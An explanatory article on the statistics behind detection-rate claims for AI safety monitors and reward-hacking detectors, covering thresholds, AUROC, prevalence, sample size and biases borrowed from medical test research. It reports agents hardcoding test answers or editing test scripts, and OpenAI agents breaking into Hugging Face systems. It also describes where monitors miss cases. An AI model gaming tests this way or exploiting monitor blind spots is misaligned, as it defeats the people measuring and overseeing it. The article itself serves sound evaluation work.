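# What evidence should back detection-rate claims for AI safety tools

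## What a detection-rate claim says

A detection rate is the share of bad cases that a detector finds. In AI safety, the bad cases are instances of misbehaviour by AI systems, and a detector is any tool that labels a system's behaviour as suspect or clean. Many detectors look for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task that the score should measure. AI developers, outside evaluators and companies that sell monitoring tools all publish detection rates. A flag from a detector can halt an AI agent in the middle of a task or pause a training run.

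The clearest examples come from programming, because programs come with tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave AI agents (language models that can run commands and edit files) 154 hard contest-programming problems. Each problem came in a folder with a problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs the tests. An honest agent writes a general algorithm, but an agent could also open the test file and write a program that prints the listed answer for each listed input, or edit the script so that every program passes. Either way, the tests pass and the problem remains unsolved. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic both hardcoded test answers, though nobody had told them to cheat.

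### The detectors

Some detectors are fixed rules. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and ran them after the agent had finished. A program that contains only the visible answers should fail these held-out tests. Another rule flagged any change to the test files. These checks are easy to run, but they made mistakes in both directions. A few honest programs failed a hidden test because they missed an edge case or ran too slowly, while three of Claude's programs passed every hidden test without solving the problem in general. Google's Gemini deleted the test script several times after solving the problem correctly, apparently to tidy up.

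A language model judge is a second model that receives a transcript, or part of one, along with instructions on what counts as misbehaviour. The transcript records the messages, tool calls, results and, where available, written reasoning from one run of an AI system. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 5,021 cases from six public datasets, asking each judge for a probability from 0 to 100 that the case was reward hacking.

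Activation probes use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. Researchers collect activations from runs known to be honest or dishonest, fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups, and apply it to new runs. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire found its signal by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored every token (a word or piece of a word) that a coding model wrote and averaged the eight highest scores, which allows a warning before the model has finished writing. Probes need access to the model's internals, so an outsider cannot run one on a closed model without the developer's help.

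When any of these detectors reviews transcripts during training, testing or use, it is a monitor.

### Four counts

Take an invented detector and 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain reward hacking.

| | Truly bad | Truly clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly bad cases that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. It is also called the detection rate, recall or true positive rate, and the remaining 10% is the miss rate. Specificity is the share of truly clean cases that the detector does not flag, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. The remaining 5% is the false positive rate, or false alarm rate.

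Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, here 90 out of 135, or 67%. A detector with a 5% false positive rate can therefore be wrong in one out of three alarms. The two rates differ because the false positive rate divides the 45 wrongly flagged transcripts by all clean cases, while the share of alarms that are wrong divides them by all flagged cases. Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that are truly bad, and falls steeply when misbehaviour is rarer than the 10% in this table.

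Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 94.5%, but a detector that never flags anything would score 90% on the same transcripts.

Sensitivity alone is just as easy to inflate, because a detector that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on examples of sycophancy, where a hint or a user's opinion sways a model's answer, and then tested it as a monitor for other misbehaviour. On coding tasks that tested for specification gaming, it flagged 93% of the bad cases and 89% of the good ones. A seller could truthfully advertise a 93% detection rate for this monitor, even though it barely distinguishes bad cases from good ones.

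### The threshold, and what AUROC leaves out

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score raises a flag. Suppose the table above came from a threshold of 0.5. Other thresholds, on the same transcripts and the same scores, might give this:

| Threshold | Bad cases flagged (of 100) | Clean cases flagged (of 900) | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
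|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98 | 180 | 98% | 20% | 35% | 81.8% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 45 | 90% | 5% | 67% | 94.5% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 9 | 70% | 1% | 89% | 96.1% |

Accuracy is highest at 0.8, where the detector misses 30 hacks out of 100. A maker who quotes the 98% from the top row beside the 1% from the bottom row is claiming a combination that the detector does not achieve at any setting in the table.

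The same trade-off between misses and false alarms also appears between detectors. Yang and colleagues found that, across 22 language models, those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). The wording of the instructions can also shift the balance. When they required judges to quote evidence for a verdict, the judges missed fewer plain safety violations but raised far more false alarms.

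AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counted as half. For the invented detector, pairing each of the 100 bad transcripts with each of the 900 clean ones gives 90,000 pairs. The AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the bad transcript scores higher, plus half the share that are tied. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.

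Joining the three points in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.97. Roughly four-fifths of that area comes from the part of the curve where the false positive rate exceeds 20%, where hardly anyone would run a monitor. Two detectors can therefore share an AUROC and have quite different false positive rates at the threshold in use. In the tests by Quan and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast both had an AUROC of 0.960, but at a threshold of 0.5 Gemini flagged 2.2% of clean cases and Grok 9.4%. Grok's figures leave out one of the six datasets, so the comparison is rough. GPT-5 Nano had a respectable AUROC of 0.817 but flagged 35% of clean cases, because its scores were high overall.

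Pooling cases from several datasets can also hide a detector's weaknesses. Ranking an obvious hack from one dataset above an obviously clean case from another raises a detector's pooled AUROC, but is little evidence of how well it handles hard cases within either. Of the judges that Quan and colleagues ran on all six datasets, the four strongest had pooled AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96, yet their sensitivity was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two datasets of multi-step tool use than on the other four. Jiang and colleagues address a related problem, that a probe could score well by recognising which programming problems are easy to cheat on. They compare only transcripts of the same problem, then average over problems.

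### What a claim has to fix

Besides omitting the threshold, the claim "Our monitor detects 90% of reward hacking" does not specify what behaviour counts as reward hacking, what unit the maker counted, the population of cases, the reference standard (the method for deciding which test cases are truly bad) or what material the detector receives. A change in any of these can change the 90% even if the detector stays the same.

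A detection rate depends on how the behaviour is defined. If an agent deletes a failing test but another test still fails, Jiang and colleagues count this as a shortcut attempt. Under a definition that requires the shortcut to succeed, the run would be clean, and a detector that flagged it would have raised a false alarm. How borderline behaviour is classified matters even more. Gabor and colleagues use a separate class for heuristic solutions, which are programs that work for many inputs but aren't meant to solve the general problem. Their GPT-5 judge marked 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as strict reward hacking, and 25.3% when heuristic solutions were included.

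A detection rate may be measured per command, per transcript or per model. If a transcript contains 200 commands, three of them bad, and a monitor flags one of the three, its detection rate is one third per command and 100% per transcript. The false alarm rate also depends on the unit. With a 1% false positive rate per command and independent errors, a clean transcript of 200 commands has an 87% chance of at least one flag. For a whole model, the question is whether it ever hacks, and one correct flag among thousands of runs might be enough to show that it does.

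The transcripts a tool was tested on may differ from those it meets in use. Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, but real ones can be far longer. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and left about 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). Task type matters as well. Gabor and colleagues report a false positive rate of 1% for GPT-5 as a judge on contest problems, while METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported 4.6% on longer and more complex tasks. The miss rates were identical, at 16.7%. Gabor and colleagues could not tell whether the gap came from the harder tasks or from METR counting heuristic solutions as hacks, because the tasks and the definition of a hack may both have differed.

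The reference standard is often another language model. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), the "ground truth" for an activation monitor was GPT-4o's judgement of the same answers. The monitor's F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value, ran from 0.76 to 1.00. Those scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, so a mistake that both made would count as a success. Jiang and colleagues also used a model, GPT-5.4, for most of their labels, but people, with help from a language model, checked 305 of the labels blind, and the two agreed on 97%. That is much better evidence, although such a check cannot settle cases where people disagree. One contest problem in *EvilGenie* had a wrong test case, and GPT-5 added special logic to satisfy it. The human reviewers called this reward hacking, but several judges passed it as legitimate,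 and Gabor and colleagues concede that the case is debatable.

Those judges had seen only the problem statement and the final program, not the test cases, so they had little chance of noticing what the special logic was for. But more material does not always help. When Quan and colleagues removed the written reasoning from transcripts, the AUROC of one small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, rose from 0.779 to 0.849, while that of the stronger Qwen Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950. A rate that a maker measured on transcripts with full reasoning therefore does not carry over to a customer whose logs omit it.

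### Who makes these claims, and what rests on them

AI developers use detectors on their own models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a sequence of activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human response. If an early layer misses a case, later layers may never examine it. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of the company's three ways of assessing alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. When monitoring is used this way, the detector's errors affect claims about the model. If a monitor flags hacking in 1% of runs, the true rate could be well above or below that, depending on how many hacks it misses and how often it flags clean runs. Anthropic has published hacking rates for Claude models from its own classifiers. Gabor and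 colleagues point out that the two system cards they examined, the documents that accompany a model's release, gave no validation data for those classifiers.

OpenAI also runs a monitor on customers' agents. It can stop a conversation, but it works after the fact, so the agent may already have completed the flagged action. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* documentation says that a flag calls for review but does not establish that the agent disobeyed, and that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

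Outside evaluators have a different reason to depend on detectors, since nobody can read everything. According to Hall and Thompson, METR had AI agents do much of the reading in the Hugging Face investigation and spent roughly $400,000 on model use. Anything those agents overlooked would probably be missing from the public findings too.

Vendors make the broadest claims. Goodfire states that its probes catch hacks that monitors of written reasoning miss and generalise well beyond their training data. It proposes using them to pause runs and to find faulty training tasks. Academic groups go further and use the detector as part of training. Jiang and colleagues penalised a coding model whenever their probe's score was high, and cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. In this use, each false alarm penalises honest work, and a hack that the probe cannot detect goes unpenalised.

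### From the test set to the world

"Catches 90% of the cases in this test set" is a count that anyone with the detector, the test set and its labels can repeat. "Catches 90% of reward hacking" is a broader claim because it covers every hack that AI systems commit, including kinds that nobody has found yet and no test set contains. Supporting the broader claim requires an argument that the test cases resemble the cases in use. That argument is harder to make when testers planted the misbehaviour or asked a model to produce it.

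A monitor's detection rate can differ greatly between kinds of misbehaviour. Yang and colleagues trained a monitor on examples of insecure code. On new examples of the same kind, its miss rate was 0.00 to two decimal places, with a false alarm rate of 3%. On coding tasks where a model had gamed the specification, it missed 86% of cases. A buyer told only that the monitor "detects misbehaviour in code" with 100% sensitivity could not know that it missed most of the specification gaming.

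## What prevalence and sample size do to a detection rate

Test sets for detectors usually contain many examples of misbehaviour, because testers need plenty to measure sensitivity. Misbehaviour may be far rarer in use, in which case a larger share of the alarms will be false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect.

### How many flags are right

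In any batch of transcripts, the share that are both bad and flagged is the prevalence times the sensitivity. The share that are clean but flagged is one minus the prevalence, times the false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

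For a detector with a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, 100,000 transcripts would on average give these results:

| Prevalence | Bad transcripts | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,500 | 4,500 | 65% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,700 | 4,900 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 85 | 4,995 | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 8.5 | 5,000 | 0.17% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most transcripts are clean in every row. The number of correct flags falls in proportion to prevalence, so at 0.1% prevalence a reviewer reads about 60 flagged transcripts for each real case.

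When prevalence is low, cutting the false positive rate can raise the positive predictive value far more than improving sensitivity does. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a false positive rate of 5%, raising sensitivity from 85% to 100% increases the positive predictive value from 1.7% to 2.0%. Keeping sensitivity at 85% and cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% increases the positive predictive value to 46%.

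A flag that is usually wrong may still be useful for selecting transcripts for a more expensive check. It multiplies the odds that a transcript is bad by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 17, so odds of 1 to 999 become 17 to 999. If a second check has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, 22% of the transcripts that both checks flag are bad, but both flag only 72% of the bad transcripts. Two language model judges that read the same misleading transcript may well make the same mistake, and the second then adds much less.

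The share of unflagged transcripts that are clean is weak evidence that a detector works. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that share is 99.98%, but 99.9% of all transcripts were clean before anyone ran the detector.

Prevalence can also change while a detector is in use. After Jiang and colleagues penalised cheating during training, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. A detector with the error rates in the table would be right in about 99% of its flags at the start of such a training run, and in 15–47% at the end.

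### The base-rate argument in computer security

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought this argument to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare an event is when judging what an alarm means. An intrusion detection system reads a network's logs and raises an alarm when somebody seems to be breaking in. Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate is the limit on such a system, contrary to what the field had thought.

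The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a small installation that logs a million records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records are intrusive. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms are real. If detection falls to 70%, 58% of alarms are still real. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect detection.

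Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. Several of the published detectors that the article compared with its requirement had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, while a few came close to meeting it. Axelsson conceded that the number of intrusions was an assumption. Any calculation of this kind has to assume the prevalence until somebody measures it. The argument is much weaker where misbehaviour is common, as it can be in training.

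Axelsson's requirement was a detection rate of 70% at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Claims about AI monitors also need to give the detection rate at a specific false positive rate, set by how many false alarms the user can review. A team that monitors 100,000 transcripts a day and can read 100 false alarms a day needs to know the detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A false positive rate of 5% would give them 5,000 false alarms a day, so the detection rate at that setting would not help them.

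At a prevalence of 0.1%, the invented detector in the previous section has positive predictive values of 0.5%, 1.8% and 6.5% at its three thresholds, from lowest to highest. The highest threshold is the most useful of the three for this purpose despite having the lowest detection rate, but about 14 out of 15 of its flags are still false. The invented test also could not have shown whether a stricter threshold reaches a false positive rate of 0.1%, because a single false alarm among its 900 clean transcripts is a rate of 0.11%.

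### How many cases a rate needs

Suppose a detector catches 93 of 103 bad cases, or 90.3%. Another 103 cases of the same sort would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.

Most textbooks calculate a 95% confidence interval as the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that this interval often contains the true rate less than 95% of the time, and that the shortfall is erratic. False positive rates are often as low as 0.5%, and with a true rate of 0.5% and 592 trials, the interval contains the true rate only 79% of the time. If a detector raises no false alarms, the interval runs from zero to zero, however few cases were tested.

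The Wilson interval, one of those that Brown and colleagues recommend, behaves much better. For x successes in n trials, with p = x ÷ n and z = 1.96, it is

(x + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²) ± [z√n ÷ (n + z²)] × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

For 93 of 103, the centre is 88.8% and the half-width 5.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from 83.0% to 94.6%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution, runs from 82.9% to 95.2%. Its lower limit is the true rate at which 93 or more catches would happen 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 93 or fewer would. Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they are wider than necessary, and Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative". With either method, this test supports a detection rate of about 83% to 95%.

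If a tool raises no false alarms on n independent clean cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − f)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the bound. Supporting a false positive rate under 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases without a false alarm, and a rate under 0.01% takes about 30,000.

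A smaller test leaves the positive predictive value almost undetermined. If a tool raises no false alarms on 300 clean cases, its false positive rate could still be anywhere from 0 to about 1%. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, that means anywhere from 8% to 100% of its flags could be correct.

Three thousand clean cases is also only a minimum, and a good detector will often fail a test of that size. If its true false positive rate is 0.05%, half the claimed limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 clean cases without a false alarm. With one false alarm, the tester needs about 4,700 clean cases to support the same claim, and with two, about 6,300. The tester should fix the size of the test in advance, because adding clean cases until the total looks good makes a favourable result too easy to get.

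*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to tests in which a model produces no harmful output. For harms that occur once in 100 prompts, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%. Rare harms are much harder to test for. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely favours the lower rate. By the same calculation, a tester needs about 4,600 clean transcripts without a false alarm before the result favours a false positive rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by ten to one.

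### Many transcripts from few tasks

These calculations all assume that cases are independent. Transcripts from the same task rarely are, because they share a problem statement, a set of files and often the same opportunity to cheat. If an odd but legitimate feature of a task triggers a false alarm in one run, it may do so in every run, in which case a hundred runs provide little more evidence than one.

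Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of cases per cluster and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of total variance that lies between clusters. This share is 0 if cases in a cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

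Suppose a test set has 3,000 clean transcripts from 30 tasks, with 100 runs of each. If ρ, the correlation between runs of the same task, is 0.1, the design effect is 10.9 and the effective sample size is about 275. If the tool raises no false alarms, the upper limit on its false positive rate is then about 1.1%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent transcripts would give. More runs of the same tasks would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 30 ÷ 0.1, or 300. Adding 30 new tasks with 100 runs each would double the effective sample size.

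Clustering also makes the sensitivity estimate less precise. If the 103 bad cases above came from 12 tasks and ρ was 0.2, they would count as about 41 independent cases, and the interval would widen from 83–95% to roughly 77–96%.

A test with no false alarms provides no data for estimating ρ, so readers need to know the number of tasks. To be cautious, they can count each task as one case. Finding no false alarms on 30 tasks is then consistent with up to 9.5% of tasks producing some. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, takes this approach. Its evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 independent components, and the paper bases its claim on the resulting upper limit of 13.9%. Counting the same components separately under each set of conditions gives 0 out of 54 and an upper limit of only 5.4%, which the paper presents only as a description.

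Running a judge several times on the same transcript adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item from a range of models. On one benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, ran 225 scenarios 30 times each, with settings that made the answers almost identical across runs. Treating the 6,750 results as independent would have understated the standard error by a factor of about 5.5. These are extreme cases, because the repeats used identical inputs. Separate runs of a task vary more, but a tester has to measure how much, because it depends on the task and the agent.

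A simple remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which computes an interval by resampling whole tasks instead of single transcripts. It draws tasks at random with replacement, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the resulting rates then reflects the number of tasks.

### Estimating the true rate of misbehaviour

People also use detectors to estimate how often a model misbehaves, and the share of flagged transcripts is a poor answer. In the table above, the detector flags 6.6% of transcripts when only 2% are bad. At a prevalence of 0.01% it still flags 5%. If the error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects the figure. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the two sources of flags:

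flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the monitor has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity and flags 660 of 10,000 transcripts, the estimated prevalence is (0.066 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.016 ÷ 0.80, or 2%.

That answer is less exact than it looks, because the error rates are themselves estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that accounts for this. If the monitor's error rates came from a calibration set of 100 bad transcripts and 1,000 clean ones, all labelled by people, the 95% interval for the prevalence is about 0.1% to 3.7%. Almost nine-tenths of the variance comes from the clean calibration cases, so monitoring another million transcripts would barely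 narrow the interval. When misbehaviour is rare, most of the labelling effort should go into clean cases. In this example, the variance is lowest with about 30 clean cases for each bad one.

The formula breaks down in several situations:

- If the sensitivity equals the false positive rate, the denominator is zero. Such a detector flags bad and clean cases equally often, so its flags contain no information about prevalence. If the two rates are merely close, small errors in either produce huge errors in the estimate.
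- If the flag rate is below the false positive rate, the estimate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points, set the estimate to zero whenever the model marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar.
- If the detector flags nothing, the formula returns zero or less, whatever the true rate. This happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026) with a judge that screened the work of AI agents handling transactions.

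Even when a detector flags nothing, evaluators who know its sensitivity can set an upper limit on the share of bad transcripts. Finding no flags in 3,000 independent transcripts puts the underlying flag rate below about 0.1%. If the detector catches one in five bad transcripts, up to about 0.5% of transcripts could be bad.

Sensitivity and flag rate also have to be measured on the same unit. *Catching One in Five* calculates that if a judge with a sensitivity of about 20% flags one case in ten, the true defect rate would be 29% to 56%. The paper offers this only as a rough illustration, because it measured sensitivity per defect type and flags per conversation turn.

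### Correcting the results of language model judges

The Rogan–Gladen formula has become popular for correcting scores from language model judges, which often grade other models' answers as correct or incorrect. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Confidence intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

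The Rogan–Gladen correction suits detectors because it still works when prevalence differs between the calibration set and real use, provided that the judge flags the same share of bad cases in both settings, and the same share of clean cases. Calibration sets often contain far more bad cases than real use does, and some rival methods become inaccurate as a result. Prediction-powered inference, for example, adds the judge's average error on the labelled cases to its raw score, and that average depends on the mix of good and bad cases.

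But if people are going to label cases, they could label a random sample of the transcripts and count the bad ones. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than this from the same number of randomly chosen labels, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, it does so only when the prevalence is between about 6% and 94%. If both are 99%, the range is 1% to 99%. For rare misbehaviour, even an excellent judge may therefore be less precise than a plain random sample, although a calibration set with extra bad or clean cases would change the comparison. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

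A more serious problem is that a judge's error rates can depend on the model it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, using Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. The gap was smaller on maths questions, where J was 0.40 for Gemma 3 and 0.52 for Qwen 2.5.

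J is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a low J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. When Fiedler calibrated a judge on one model and used that calibration to compare two models, one comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. In simulations with a weak judge and a large mismatch, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting it with an interval before trusting a corrected comparison.

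Using outdated error rates could also mislead a developer who compares hacking rates across model versions. Suppose an old and a new model both hack in 2% of runs, and the monitor's false positive rate is 5% for both. The monitor catches 85% of the old model's hacks but only 50% of the new model's, which are subtler. It therefore flags 6.6% of the old model's runs and 5.9% of the new model's. Correcting both figures with the old model's error rates gives estimated hacking rates of 2% and 1.1%, so hacking appears to have fallen by almost half even though the true rate is unchanged.

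*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* is a good example of careful reporting. Its GPT-5.4 judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% on 164 labelled pairs of comments. The study then applied the judge to 65,704 pairs and computed intervals by resampling whole papers and varying the judge's two error rates. The labelled set had no pairs in which people wrote both comments, and the study states that applying the error rates to such pairs is a plausible but untested assumption.

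### Whether the measured sensitivity applies in use

Every formula above assumes the sensitivity is known. Kaur lists three conditions for a test result to support a claim about performance in use: the sample is large enough, the test inputs resemble those in use, and performance extends beyond the particular items tested. Confidence intervals and sample-size calculations address only the first condition.

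A detector's overall sensitivity is an average over kinds of misbehaviour, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose a detector catches 92% of hardcoded answers and 22% of subtler hacks. On a test set with nine hardcoded answers for every subtle hack, its overall sensitivity is 85%. If the two are equally common in use, its sensitivity falls to 57%. Testing on 10,000 cases with the original mix would give the 85% figure a very narrow confidence interval, but it would still be 28 points too high for that use. Makers have good reason to report sensitivity by kind, because a user who knows both rates and the new mix can then calculate the new overall sensitivity.

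The false positive rate has the same weakness. Axelsson discusses an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which testers inserted attacks into simulated network traffic. Detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the systems. False alarm rates did not rise similarly, and Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless traffic was of the same kind in training and testing. A detector tuned to that traffic could raise few false alarms in the test but many more on a real network, where people do harmless things that the testers never simulated.

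Evaluators can account for known differences in the mix of misbehaviour by reweighting the detection rates measured for each kind. They can't do this for a kind that is missing from the test set, because its detection rate hasn't been measured, and adding more cases of the familiar kinds doesn't measure it.

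## What medical research found about flawed accuracy studies

Medical researchers were dealing with misleading detection rates long before anyone monitored AI systems. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed a series of studies to find out why many medical tests had proved worthless after a promising start. The two main problems were that some studies covered too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, and others did not keep the interpretation of the test separate from the decision about who was really ill. Later researchers identified more flaws and measured how much each one distorts the results.

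### Spectrum bias

Researchers now use the term "spectrum bias" for the problem of testing on too narrow a range of patients. Severe disease is usually easier to detect than mild disease, so a study full of severe cases overstates sensitivity. Healthy volunteers rarely have anything that resembles the disease, so using them as the comparison group overstates specificity.

Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, give an example from emergency medicine. When patients arrive short of breath, doctors can test for acute heart failure by measuring a hormone called BNP. One study of this test included 842 patients whose breathlessness had some other cause. Of these, 72 had a chronic heart problem and also had high BNP levels. The test's specificity was 76%. Without those 72 patients, it would have been about 82% at the same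 threshold. They made up only 9% of the comparison group, but the test must have wrongly flagged most of them.

Honest transcripts that look like hacks matter in the same way when someone tests a monitor. For example, Gemini tends to delete the test script after solving a problem correctly. A tester who leaves out such transcripts will measure a lower false positive rate than users will see.

Leaving out borderline cases can also make a test look more accurate than it is. Kohn and colleagues compare three studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Two, with 146 patients in total, found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. They used convenience samples and may have dropped unclear scans. The third enrolled 183 consecutive patients and required the operator to give a yes-or-no answer for every scan. It found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Dropping every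 transcript on which human labellers disagree from a test set could inflate an AI monitor's measured accuracy just as much.

### Verification bias

If doctors order biopsies mainly for patients with abnormal scans, they will confirm most of the cancers that the scan detected and find few of those it missed. This is verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented screening programme for 500 people:

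| | Biopsy found cancer | Biopsy found no cancer | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was negative for 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%.

In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a correction that assumes the unchecked people in each row have cancer at the same rate as the checked ones. Biopsies found cancer in two-thirds of the people checked after an abnormal scan, so about 67 of all 100 people in that row would have it. They found cancer in one in eight of those checked after a normal scan, so about 50 of all 400 people in that row would have it. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a corrected sensitivity of 57%. Its corrected specificity is 91%.

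*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the correction assumes only the test result determined who was checked. If doctors also chose people for biopsy because of their symptoms, the 40 people biopsied after normal scans do not represent the other 360.

The corrected figure can also depend on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found this problem in a published study of a cervical cancer test. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one missed case among the women doctors checked would have reduced it to 70%.

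Positive predictive value does not have this problem, as long as only the test result determines who is checked. In an example by the statistician Alonzo, it was 47% both among all patients and among those whom doctors had checked. A team that reads only flagged transcripts can therefore learn what share of its monitor's flags are correct, but not what share of hacks the monitor catches.

To estimate sensitivity, the team also has to read a large random sample of unflagged transcripts. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts, and reviewers confirm that 300 of the flagged ones are hacks. The reviewers then read 1,000 random unflagged transcripts and find no hacks. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts, or about 297, could still be hacks, so the monitor's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 50% to 100%. To show that it exceeds 90%, the reviewers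 would have to read about 8,900 unflagged transcripts without finding a hack.

### How much study design inflates accuracy

To compare flawed and sound studies across many tests, researchers used a single measure of accuracy, the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds that a test flags a sick person divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one. For a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, it is (90 ÷ 10) ÷ (5 ÷ 95), or 171. The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the ratio in studies with a particular flaw divided by the ratio in studies without it. A value above 1 means the flawed studies reported better accuracy.

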